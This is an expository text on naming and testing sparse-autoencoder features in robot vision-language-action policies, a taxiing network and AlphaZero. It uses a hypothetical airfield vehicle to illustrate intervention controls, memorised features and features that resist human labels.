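### How a feature can follow a concept that the policy ignores

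Consider a simplified policy that sets the brakes from two topic values, p and q. One rises with dark objects and the other with the shadows they cast, and in every recorded drive the two values were equal. This rule fits those drives for any value of k:

braking = q + k(p − q)

When p equals q, the second term is zero and braking equals q. But if the engineer raises p by 1 and leaves q alone, braking changes by k. If k = 0, p has no effect on braking. If k = −1, p still predicts braking perfectly on the recordings, but raising it makes the vehicle brake less. More recordings of the same kind can't show which k is right, because p and q are equal in every image.

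*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an edit moves a network's activations in a direction in which they never varied in the recordings, the recordings alone can't determine the size or sign of the edit's effect. Someone with access to the network can learn more by calculating the *gradient*, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each of the network's numbers.

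Researchers tested two ways of predicting a feature's effect by removing single features from four language models. The gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97% of cases. A linear formula fitted to how the feature and the output vary together was right in only 17 to 35%. The formula looks worse than guessing partly because it used only the last position in the text, where many of the features never fired. It therefore often predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

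In one example, chosen after the main analysis, a model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first by association barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this edit was only a quarter as large.

Gradients are reliable only for small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activity, the gradient's predictions were badly wrong for most of them. Each action a robot takes also changes its next camera image, so a gradient for one action can't predict where the arm will be twenty steps later, and finding that out requires running the robot.

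### Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone

The airfield policy takes its topic values as inputs, so the engineer can simply overwrite number 5. With a sparse autoencoder, the feature is one part of a larger activation vector x, and the edit takes a few more steps:

1. Encode x to get the activities a₁, a₂, …, and rebuild the vector from them as x̂.
2. Keep the leftover x − x̂, the part of the activation that the autoencoder missed.
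3. Change the activity of feature i from aᵢ to a new value aᵢ′, and leave all the others as they were.
4. Rebuild the vector from the changed activities and add the leftover back.
5. Pass the result to the rest of the network, let the robot act, and repeat at the next step.

Everything except feature i cancels out, which leaves

x′ = x + (aᵢ′ − aᵢ)uᵢ

where uᵢ is the feature's direction. Jin and colleagues used this formula on robot policies. Without step 4's leftover, the edit would include the reconstruction error that by itself stopped OpenVLA from completing tasks.

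Suppose x = (1.7, 1.2), the feature's direction is (0.8, 0.6) and its activity is 2. With no fixed offset and no other active features, the rebuilt vector is (1.6, 1.2) and the leftover is (0.1, 0).

| Edit | New activity | Edited vector | Effect while the feature is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | (0.1, 0) | None |
| Scaling by one half | 1 | (0.9, 0.6) | None |
| Clamping at 3 | 3 | (2.5, 1.8) | Switches the feature on |

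Zeroing a feature shows whether the robot needs it when it would normally fire. Clamping it to a high value shows whether it is enough to cause an action, even when it would normally be off. A feature can pass one test and fail the other.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, followed the same steps with image networks. They found a feature that seemed to stand for blue feathers and suppressed it in a picture of a blue jay. The predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another network, they suppressed a "sand" feature across a whole beach scene. The network then classified the sandy patches as "earth, ground" and "water", while its output for the rest of the picture hardly changed. These are individual examples, but they are persuasive because the changes and their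 locations could be predicted from the features' labels. If the pictures had only become harder to classify, the evidence would have been much weaker.

### Controls for the size of the push

A large enough change to a network's activity may disturb the robot, whatever the changed feature stands for. Researchers therefore repeat the edit with other features active in the same network and with random directions. The edit along a random direction must be the same size as the original edit. Since uᵢ has length one, the size of an edit is the difference between aᵢ′ and aᵢ.

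In the action expert of π0.5, Jin and colleagues scaled one selected feature per task to 60% of its activity. For comparison, they moved the activation the same distance in other directions, recalculating that distance at every step.

| Edit in the action expert of π0.5 | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| Selected autoencoder feature | 77.0% |
| Principal component | 79.5% |
| Single raw coordinate | 83.0% |
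| Random direction | 89.0% |

The feature caused the largest fall, 22 points, but a random direction also produced a fall of 10 points. The principal component, a direction in which the activations vary strongly, caused almost as large a fall as the feature. Someone who had tested only the feature would have attributed the whole fall to it.

A third control is a direction fitted to labelled examples of the concept. If steering along even that direction doesn't change the robot's behaviour, the researchers may be intervening at the wrong layer or too weakly.

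The airfield vehicle needs its own control test because its topic values must add up to one. Suppose topic 3 is at 0.72, topics 2 and 5 are at 0.10 each, and the rest share 0.08. If the engineer raises topic 5 to 0.50 and shrinks the others in proportion, topic 3 falls to 0.40. The policy drives faster when topic 3 is high, so the vehicle would slow down even if topic 5 had no effect. Raising topic 2 to 0.50 instead lowers topic 3 by the same amount. If the vehicle slows equally in both tests, topic 5 isn't what slowed it.

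### Clamping features named for movements

Ahmed and colleagues clamped features at 1.5 times the highest activity they had reached in training, at every step of a run. They did this with OpenVLA in simulation, on the held-out tasks. For each movement they counted the share of steps on which the robot's action pointed the named way. The fourteen concepts they tested are seven movements, such as up or +x, spread over three collections of tasks. Five of them show the range of results:

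| Tasks and movement | No clamp | Clamped feature | Other features | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, +x | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Goal, +y | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Goal, turning | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Spatial, down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Object, down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

For twelve of the fourteen, one feature raised the share from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. After twenty steps, the arm was 5 to 22 cm further along the named axis, except for the turn, which has no such distance. The controls never raised the share by more than 0.08 on these twelve. This is strong evidence that OpenVLA's movements depend on these features, and it's more specific than a fall in success would be, because the arm had to move in one particular direction.

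The two weak results were both for moving down. When the researchers pushed along the combined direction of all the features with that name, the share rose to 1.00 both times, so several features probably contribute to the movement. Combining features didn't help for −x on the Spatial tasks, where the share was 0.99 with a single feature but only 0.20 with the combined direction, so features with the same name apparently can have different effects.

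Clamping a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded activity also puts the policy in a state it never reached in training. This shows that the feature can drive the arm, but not how much it contributes at its usual strength. A name for the robot's state, such as "bowl grasped", passed only the naming rule. A comparable test of that name might be to clamp the feature while the gripper is empty and check whether the arm still moves toward the plate.

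### The "+x" feature that moves the arm towards −x

On π0.5, as mentioned earlier, clamping the "+x" feature cut the share of steps along +x from 0.36 to 0.06.

The invented braking rule shows how this can happen. With k = −1, braking = 2q − p. As long as p and q rise together, a high p goes with hard braking, but raising p alone reduces braking. Something similar may happen in π0.5, although Ahmed and colleagues don't identify what corresponds to q.

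They defend the label by arguing that the reversal lies in how π0.5 encodes its decisions, and they cite the gradient as evidence. They compared it with nine named features, which had precisions between 0.906 and 0.990, and with four directions they had fitted directly to the labels. The gradient pointed against all of them, with cosine similarities between −0.08 and −0.26. These values are small, but larger in magnitude than the about 0.03 typical of random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space. Since directions trained on correct labels show the same reversal, neither the autoencoder nor the naming rule seems to have caused it.

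They also looked for features that do push the arm towards +x. Of the twenty features most closely aligned with the gradient, fourteen had "−x" as their closest label, but with precisions of 0.04 to 0.37, far too low to meet the naming rule. Clamping one of them raised the share of steps along +x from 0.36 to 1.00 and cut task success from 100% to zero.

The label "+x" is therefore accurate as a prediction, but most people who read "the arm moved towards +x because the +x feature was on" will infer that the arm would have moved less in that direction without the feature. The clamping result suggests the opposite. An operator who sees somebody standing on the +x side might suppress the feature to keep the arm away. If the relationship also holds at lower activity, this would push the arm towards that person. A clumsier but safer entry would be "fires before movement towards +x; raising it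 drives the arm towards −x".

### Switching features off during key moments

Jin and colleagues mostly tested features by zeroing them. Their main candidates were "event-aligned" features, which change at key moments. They compared these with the features that were most active over the whole task and with random active features. They zeroed each feature separately and averaged the success rates.

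| Where they zeroed a feature | No edit | Event-aligned | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, images and language | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0–15.2% | 0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

The ranges cover four layers in each part of π0.5. On OpenVLA, a feature's timing was clearly informative about its effect on performance. Zeroing event-aligned features reduced performance by 19.2 points, compared with 4.5 points for zeroing the most active ones. Three of the five event-aligned features caused nearly all of the larger drop.

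In the part of π0.5 that processes images and language, intervening on features had almost no effect. In the action expert, nearly any strongly active feature was indispensable, whether or not its activity changed at key moments. The same method therefore gave three quite different results, and a researcher who had tested only one of these networks could have confidently generalized from it.

Part of the collapse may come from keeping a feature at zero for an entire run. In a separate test on the action expert's last layer, the researchers chose starting points from which the unedited robot always succeeded. Success averaged 16.7% with one event-aligned feature off throughout. It averaged 71.1% with the feature off for only the last 30 steps before the expected finish, compared with 91.7% for a random feature. The shorter test is a better test of a label that describes one moment, because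 the robot reaches that moment in a normal state.

### How far these policies rely on the camera

A network can contain information, such as a robot's instruction, and largely ignore it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave five vision-language-action models an empty instruction and measured how often they still completed the intended task. In the "Object" tasks, a model can mostly infer the goal from the scene, while in the "Goal" tasks, several actions could be correct in the same scene.

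| Policy | Object tasks: instruction → none | Goal tasks: instruction → none |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |

The fifth model, SmolVLA, fell from 89.2% to zero on the Object tasks, so reliance on the camera varies greatly between models. An empty instruction is also an unusual input, and some of the failures may come from that rather than from the missing information.

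Still, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object tasks barely depended on its instruction, although a simple classifier could identify the kind of instruction from the late layers of every model with over 99% accuracy. When the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Someone could find a feature that fires only on "do not" and report that the robot recognises prohibitions, even though the robot still does what it was told not to do.

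Grant and colleagues also replaced whole activations instead of single features. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them into the last two layers of the action expert while the robot was in a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm's actions followed the recorded task more closely than the new one. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect. The rates were lower for SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

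In a test on a physical arm, the researchers moved the target object 10 to 15 cm after making the recording. With the recorded activations in place, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, even when this meant closing its hand on nothing. They conclude that π0.5 stores a movement tied to fixed coordinates rather than a general idea of the task.

That conclusion seems somewhat too strong. The last two layers come just before the output, so the recording may consist largely of commands already worked out for the old position. Without the recording, the arm went to the object's new position, so earlier parts of the network must use the image to locate it. The experiment still raises a problem for labels. If a mug stood in the same place in every training run, a feature for "mug" and a feature for "that place" would fire on the same images, and clamping either one would send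 the arm to the same spot. Researchers would have to move the mug to tell which name is right.

### What a taxiing aircraft's network uses

Most people would expect TaxiNet to judge the aircraft's distance from the centre line by looking at the painted lines. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, tested which parts of the image determine the estimate, using a network that they had trained on TaxiNet images of 27 by 54 pixels. They looked for a set A of pixels with this property:

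if x′ = x inside A, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i outside A, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Here x is the original image, x′ is a changed one, and f is the network's estimate. If the pixels in A stay fixed, no combination of small changes to the other pixels can move the estimate by more than δ. The software goes through the pixels one at a time, starting with those that seem to matter least. It lets each pixel vary together with all those it has already ruled out. If a verification program proves that the estimate moves by no more than δ, the software rules out this pixel too. Otherwise, it adds the pixel to A.

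With ε at 5%, the sets included much of the centre line and the outline of a more distant line, as people would expect. But they also included the bottom middle of the image, even in two pictures where the aircraft was more than 3 metres from the centre line. Wu and colleagues explain that the network has to use where the line is absent as well as where it is present. Plain tarmac in that spot helps locate the aircraft, because a line there would mean that the aircraft was somewhere else.

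A label such as "centre line" would hide this. A mechanic who reads it might worry about worn paint but not about a pale streak on bare tarmac, which could matter just as much. The method is limited because taking the pixels in a different order can produce a different set, and because changes of 5% are far smaller than those a puddle or a shadow would cause.

Shadows affected Boeing's own version. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes about 4,000 simulated runs, in which the aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centre line and had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it and stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Its performance was erratic on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright and easy to see, but not on cloudy ones. The researchers looked through the images and noticed that the aircraft's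 shadow moved across the picture after noon.

They then reran the clear day with shadows switched off in the simulator. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared, so the shadow was a cause. Tyre marks, which they had listed as a possible disturbance, made a negligible difference. When they repeated the failed runs with the true position fed to the steering controller, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network's estimates.

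Removing a shadow from the scene changes every internal feature that responds to it, so this test can't show which feature caused the error. At the airfield, the engineer can combine the two kinds of test. The vehicle brakes when there is a shadow on the ground. The engineer leaves the shadow in place but holds topic 5 at the value it had without the shadow. If the vehicle now drives on, the shadow causes braking through topic 5. If it still brakes, another topic is causing it to brake.

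### When the edit changes nothing

An intervention can fail for several reasons even if the robot uses the concept, and the robot studies contain examples of most of them.

If removing a feature has no effect, other features may be doing the same job. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tested, which they attribute to concepts being spread over several features. Jin and colleagues saw this directly in the part of π0.5 that processes images and language. Zeroing one feature at its first layer had little effect, but zeroing 16 random active features together cut success on the Goal tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%.

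The edit may also come too late in the network. Zeroing 16 features at layer 16 of the same part had almost no effect, because most of the information had already passed to the action expert. π0.5 discards the output of that part's final layer, so editing that output cannot affect the robot, however important the feature's concept is.

An edit can be too weak to reveal an effect. Scaling OpenVLA's selected features to 60% left success at 72.5%, compared with 72.0% without an edit, even though zeroing event-aligned features had lowered the same policy's success by 19.2 points.

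Success rates can also miss an edit's effect on how the robot moves. Among OpenVLA runs that succeeded both with and without the edit, zeroing an event-aligned feature shifted the arm's path by 4.47 cm on average, compared with 1.84 cm for a random feature.

Finally, there may be too few runs. If the engineer zeroes topic 5 in front of a cart 20 times and the vehicle brakes every time, the true rate of failing to brake could still be as high as 14%. A vehicle with that failure rate would brake 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 20 runs aren't enough to show that people can safely work in front of it.

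### When the edit changes a great deal

Large effects are also easy to misread. In π0.5's action expert, zeroing almost any strongly active feature made the robot fail, so failure there is weak evidence of what a particular feature means. Jin and colleagues tested whether the effects were specific to a task by choosing features for an event in one task, then suppressing them in that task and in a different one. On OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. For the action expert, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. The features probably contribute to general skills such as reaching and grasping, so a name taken from one task's event would be too narrow.

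Even an effect that looks specific can be misleading. The same researchers scaled six features of the action expert, three chosen by ranking and three at random, while the robot moved a bowl. When they multiplied the activity of feature 948, one of the random ones, by 1.5, the robot lifted the bowl an extra 6.1 cm, and all 30 attempts succeeded. On another task, a feature chosen by ranking added 7.2 cm. If they had found feature 948 first and called it "lift height", the video would have seemed to strongly confirm that name.

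Later tests with other features gave less consistent results. Multiplying feature 21 by 1.5 raised the bowl by 0.9 cm, but doubling it added only 0.6 cm. When the robot received an unrelated instruction, amplifying the feature didn't raise the bowl at all. Amplifying another feature made the robot lift a milk carton higher than usual, but no higher than amplifying a random feature did. A single random feature is a poor control because it may happen to have a strong effect itself. A sample of random features is needed to show how large an effect must be to count as unusual.

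If the engineer at the airfield clamps topic 5 and the vehicle halts, that doesn't confirm the label "obstacle", because a damaged policy may also stop, as OpenVLA often did when its activations were slightly wrong. A better test is to set topic 5 to zero. The vehicle should then drive into a foam cart that it would otherwise stop for, while still steering normally and slowing for bends. A broken policy would be unlikely to pass this test.

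Passing that test would show that the vehicle brakes through topic 5, but it wouldn't help the engineer choose between "obstacle" and "dark patch". The engineer makes the same change to the same number under either name, and the vehicle responds identically.

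## Deciding that a feature has no human name

Topic 5 at the airfield now has the label "dark patch". Suppose the engineer runs the same tests on the remaining topics, and every label proposed for topics 2, 6 and 7 fails. These topics are now *unnamed features*, features with no label that has passed the tests. The engineer should find out why the labels failed, because some of these topics can still get an accurate description, and others point to a problem with the method or the robot.

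### Why every label may fail

A feature may mix unrelated things. Topic 2 fires on 100 held-out images, of which 48 show a windsock, 45 a floodlight mast and 7 neither. "Windsock" has a precision of 0.48 and "floodlight mast" 0.45, so both labels fail, but "windsock or floodlight mast" reaches 0.93. Firings that fall into separate groups, each with its own obvious name, are a sign of a mixture. The engineer shouldn't accept the joint label straight away, because adding enough alternatives with "or" will produce a passing label for any feature. The engineer should first test topic 2 on pictures of flagpoles and radio aerials. If it fires on those too, "tall thin object" is probably the better label, and if it doesn't, the topic is a mixture.

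The opposite problem is *feature splitting*, where several features share one concept. Topic 6 fires on baggage carts in the shade, with a precision of 0.95 but a recall of 0.40 for "baggage cart". Topic 1 fires on carts in sunlight, with a recall of 0.45. A rule that requires a recall of 0.5 rejects the label for both topics, although together they detect 85% of the carts. A sign of splitting is that a label is precise and another feature fires on the examples it misses. The remedy is to name the two features as a pair. Splitting seems to be common in robot policies. The system that Ahmed and colleagues built to detect failures of π0.5 in simulation uses 4,425 named features for 31 concepts, an average of about 143 per concept.

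In feature absorption, a feature's misses are concentrated in one subtype, and a narrower feature fires on exactly those cases. For example, the feature for "sta" words stayed off for "state". The label "vehicle, except fuel trucks" is clumsy but accurate, and it includes the exception a ground worker needs to know.

Some features are artefacts of the extraction. They may vanish when the engineer repeats the training from another random start, or appear equally often in an untrained network. Other features are inactive and need no name. When Ahmed and colleagues fitted an autoencoder to an untrained copy of OpenVLA, 84% of its features went unused. In one sample of 20 features from the trained OpenVLA, Swann and colleagues could not interpret four, two of which were inactive.

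### Features that memorised their training episodes

A feature may also be memorised, firing only on particular recordings. A person can often describe such a feature ("the office with the chess board"), but the description is useless in a new building. Swann and colleagues could therefore find most of their sampled features interpretable and still class nearly all features as memorised.

They measured four things about each feature:

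- **Episode coverage (c)** is the share of all episodes in which the feature fires at least once.
- **Mean onset count (o)** is how many times it switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes in which it fires.
- **Mean activation magnitude (a)** is its peak activity in an episode, averaged over the same episodes.
- **Relative run length (r)** is the average length of one firing as a fraction of the episode.

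A general feature for grasping should fire in many episodes, in short bursts. A memorised one should fire in few episodes and stay on for a long time. The researchers labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets, half of them general and half memorised, and fitted a formula to each set. For the simulated LIBERO tasks, the formula was:

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

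They then applied the formulas to every active feature at several layers of each policy. DROID is a collection of recordings of real robot arms in many places.

| Policy and data | Active features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO (40 tasks) | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 tasks) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal (10 tasks) | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

The formula misses some general features, as Swann and colleagues acknowledge. One feature fired in 73% of LIBERO episodes, always within the first 20 steps and regardless of scene or task. It probably stands for the arm's starting position. Its values were o = 1.00, c = 0.732, a = 0.037 and r = 0.127, which give a 0.27 probability of being general, so the formula classed it as memorised. Even if it had fired in every episode, the probability would have risen only to 0.37, because it switches on once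 per episode and the formula gives higher probabilities to features that switch on repeatedly.

Another feature, from DROID, fired when the robot grasped a lid, whether the lid was metal, glass, paper or plastic. It was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions contained the word "lid". It also fired in 336 other episodes, with tasks such as opening a pot, which the robot does by grasping the lid. Few tasks involve lids, so the formula mistakenly classed this feature as memorised too. To an engineer who took the labels from the instructions, the name "lid" would have seemed right only 26% of the time, because only 116 of the 452 episodes in which the feature fired mention a lid.

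The hand-labelled examples are also a weak check on the formula. It classified all 30 LIBERO examples correctly when the researchers held out each one in turn. But they had left out ambiguous features, and they had chosen the labels partly by looking at coverage and onset count, which are also inputs to the formula.

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data produces more general features. The comparison between LIBERO and DROID is less clear than it appears in the table, because each dataset had its own formula for estimating whether a feature is general. For a feature that fires once, briefly and weakly, in half of all episodes, the LIBERO formula gives a probability of about 0.20 of being general, and the DROID formula gives about 0.53. Some of the difference between 97% and 89% may therefore come from the different formulas.

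### The dispute over how much is memorised

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the high share of memorised features partly to averaging all the tokens of a frame. They also object to names that a person chose by looking at some episodes and never tested on other episodes.

The objection to averaging is plausible. Most of a frame is background, which stays the same throughout a recording and differs between scenes, so averaging over the frame could well make features for scenes easier to find than features for a grasp. Swann and colleagues also tried using a separate vector for each word of the instruction, and found fewer than ten general features per layer. But they still averaged the image patches from each camera, so this didn't test the effect of keeping the patches separate.

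The objection to hand naming is weaker. The formula that counted memorised features uses only the four measurements and no names, although it relied on the 30 hand-labelled examples. Swann and colleagues also required a general feature's pattern to recur in held-out episodes, but they judged this by eye.

Ahmed and colleagues have good evidence that general features exist, since many of their names held on new episodes, but they don't show that such features are common. Each OpenVLA autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which at most 59 (0.4%) kept a name for the robot's state or next action. Swann and colleagues classed 42 of 9,389 OpenVLA features (also 0.4%) as general. The share is higher on π0.5, where the failure detector used 4,425 named features out of 36,864 across six autoencoders (12%), though not all of those names had passed the test on new episodes.

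The two percentages for OpenVLA measure different things, so their closeness is partly coincidence. An unnamed feature in Ahmed and colleagues' work may respond to something missing from their list of concepts, so it is not necessarily memorised. Their standard for generality is also lower in one respect, because a name can hold if the feature fires in five held-out episodes, or 7% of the 72 episodes with new starting arrangements. Swann and colleagues describe general features as typically covering 20 to 90% of episodes.

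The two groups also used different kinds of autoencoder, and Ahmed and colleagues gave theirs at least four times as many features relative to the layer's size. Researchers could test the effect of averaging directly by training one autoencoder on averaged tokens and another on separate tokens from the same policy, then applying both groups' measures to each.

In *Beyond Task Success*, a third group, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), got different numbers with a related method. They added three measures of how well a feature predicts future states and actions, and sorted features from seven policies into memorised ones and two general types. On π0.5, they classed 64% of the features for the current image as memorised, and 44% of those for actions. For another policy, X-VLA, the figures were 99% and 37%. Across all the policies and parts, the memorised share ranged from 2% to 99%. They call their classifications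 weak and probabilistic, and they read different layers from Swann and colleagues, so their results don't show that the earlier figures are wrong. But the results make it hard to believe that robot policies have a single memorised share, or even that one policy does.

For the airfield, checking the topic itself matters more than settling the dispute. If 90 of topic 7's 100 firings come from one drive, no label for it will apply to other drives. The engineer should also find out whether such a topic affects what the vehicle does. When Swann and colleagues amplified memorised features, the robot sometimes moved in a fixed direction and sometimes seemed to replay behaviour from its training.

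### Chess concepts that players learned without a label

Suppose instead that topic 7 fires on many drives, reappears after retraining from another random start and consistently affects the braking, but nobody can say what its images have in common. The topic may track a real pattern that people have no word for. To test this, the engineer can show colleagues images on which the topic fires and others on which it doesn't, then ask them to sort new images into the two groups.

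The best evidence that people can learn this way comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Much of what it learned has familiar names. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts it had learned that have no familiar name.

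They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves. For each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activity with the smallest possible total size ‖v‖₁ (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) that met this condition:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

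Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activity at the same step of a worse line. The direction v therefore represents something the better line has more of. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small favours directions that use few of the network's activation values. Other positions that meet the same condition serve as examples of the concept.

Most of these directions were not worth teaching. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final one on a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the directions. The researchers also removed 27.1% of the remainder because those directions were not consistently easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which left about 17 of every 1,000.

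Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

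Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With those counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so some improvement seems likely.

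It is less certain whether the players learned the particular concepts or just learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but think players of this level are less susceptible to it. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept's examples with randomly chosen positions. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, and four people are too few to settle the question.

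The researchers tried to describe the concepts. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the Black king, and most players would continue the attack, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept roughly as moving pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it. They also admit it isn't clear what unites the examples of another concept.

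Concepts without names may be more common near a network's output. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or hold human concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

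The airfield engineer can add a comparison group, which the grandmasters' test lacked. One group of colleagues studies 20 images sorted by whether topic 7 fires, and the other studies the same images sorted at random. Each person then sorts 40 new images, half of which make the topic fire. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 27 or more right. If the first group regularly does that well and the second doesn't, topic 7 responds to something that people can learn to recognise, even though they can't name it.

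### Coining a word

People could coin a word for a regularity that they can learn but not name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that this should be normal practice, because people and machines divide up the world differently. In their view, a useful new word is specific enough to be informative but general enough to use often. People can also combine it with other words, which is hard to do with a paragraph of description.

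Hewitt and colleagues also argue that a new word protects researchers against seeing what they hope to see. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that followed the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. This name is similar to McDermott's "G0034", but it still contains the word "sentiment", and a hurried reader will probably ignore the M. An invented word without a familiar root would be safer.

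One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but reply that relying on such descriptions would stifle communication. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house each time they mentioned one, and could not form the word "houseboat".

As a demonstration, they added new words to the language model Gemma, training only the numbers that represent each word. One word was meant to capture what Gemma itself considers a good answer. They then asked Gemma for "extremely good" and "extremely not good" answers, with the new word in place of "good". Gemma rated its own answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 for the first request and 3.2 for the second, so the word affects the model in roughly the intended way. But the experiment did not test whether people who learn the word can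 predict what Gemma will do, and an explanation for a ground worker would need to make such predictions possible.

### What to offer instead of a label

The right substitute for a name depends on the reader. An engineer can work with a neutral code and example images. Swann and colleagues publish a browser where visitors can look up a feature by number and see the ten episodes that activate it most strongly, with the peak moment from each. For topic 7, the engineer should add weak activations and near misses, since the strongest examples can be unrepresentative.

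A ground worker has no time to study a gallery of examples before stepping in front of a vehicle. Coining a term for a feature is worthwhile only if the feature matters often enough to justify training, and if workers who learn the term can predict new cases. Otherwise it is better to tell workers that the vehicle sometimes brakes for a reason nobody can yet describe.

The engineer can also start from the worker's vocabulary instead of the robot's features. Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) proposed explaining a system's decisions in terms of concepts that the user supplies, and detecting when those concepts do not suffice. Suppose a worker's list is "obstacle ahead", "runway in view" and "wet ground". The engineer finds two moments at which all three concepts have the same values and the vehicle has the same speed, but it brakes in only one of them. No rule that uses only these concepts and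 the speed can predict both outcomes, so the list is missing something. The worker can look at the two images and suggest what to add, perhaps "shadow on the ground". If nobody can suggest a concept that separates such pairs, the list stays incomplete and the engineer should say so in the explanation.

In the work of Ahmed and colleagues, a language model wrote notes on failed attempts using only the concepts on a fixed list. It identified the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and a mechanical rule that used the same information was right for 16. The researchers attribute the low score to the list, which didn't cover the phases of a task that distinguish one type of failure from another.

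### Why some features should stay unnamed

Requiring a label for every feature guarantees false labels if some features match no concept on the engineer's list. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 features follow a listed concept. If every feature gets its best available label, the other 700 get false ones, so at least 70% of the labels are wrong. If labels must instead pass a test that accepts 80% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, the test leaves 240 true labels and 7 false ones, so about 3% are wrong. However, 60 features that could have had a name don't get one.

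Ahmed and colleagues' naming rule leaves a feature unnamed if no concept meets the rule's minimum standards. A rule that always chose the closest concept would have named every feature, and even the random directions they used for comparison.

An engineer who reports the unnamed share should say which features it is a share of. In the autoencoder that Mai and colleagues fitted to the action part of π0.5, 88% of the features never fired, leaving 242 active. If someone named 100 of those, the unnamed share would be 59% of the active features but 95% of all features. The share also depends on the list of concepts and the minimum standards, so the report should include both. It should also give the number of different concepts, because a hundred features that all mean "gripper closing" explain little more than one does.

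Counting unnamed features also gives every feature equal weight. At the airfield, only two of the eight topics, 2 and 7, could be unnamed and still cause most of the unexpected braking. The engineer can estimate their influence by holding each topic at its average value and measuring how much the braking changes.

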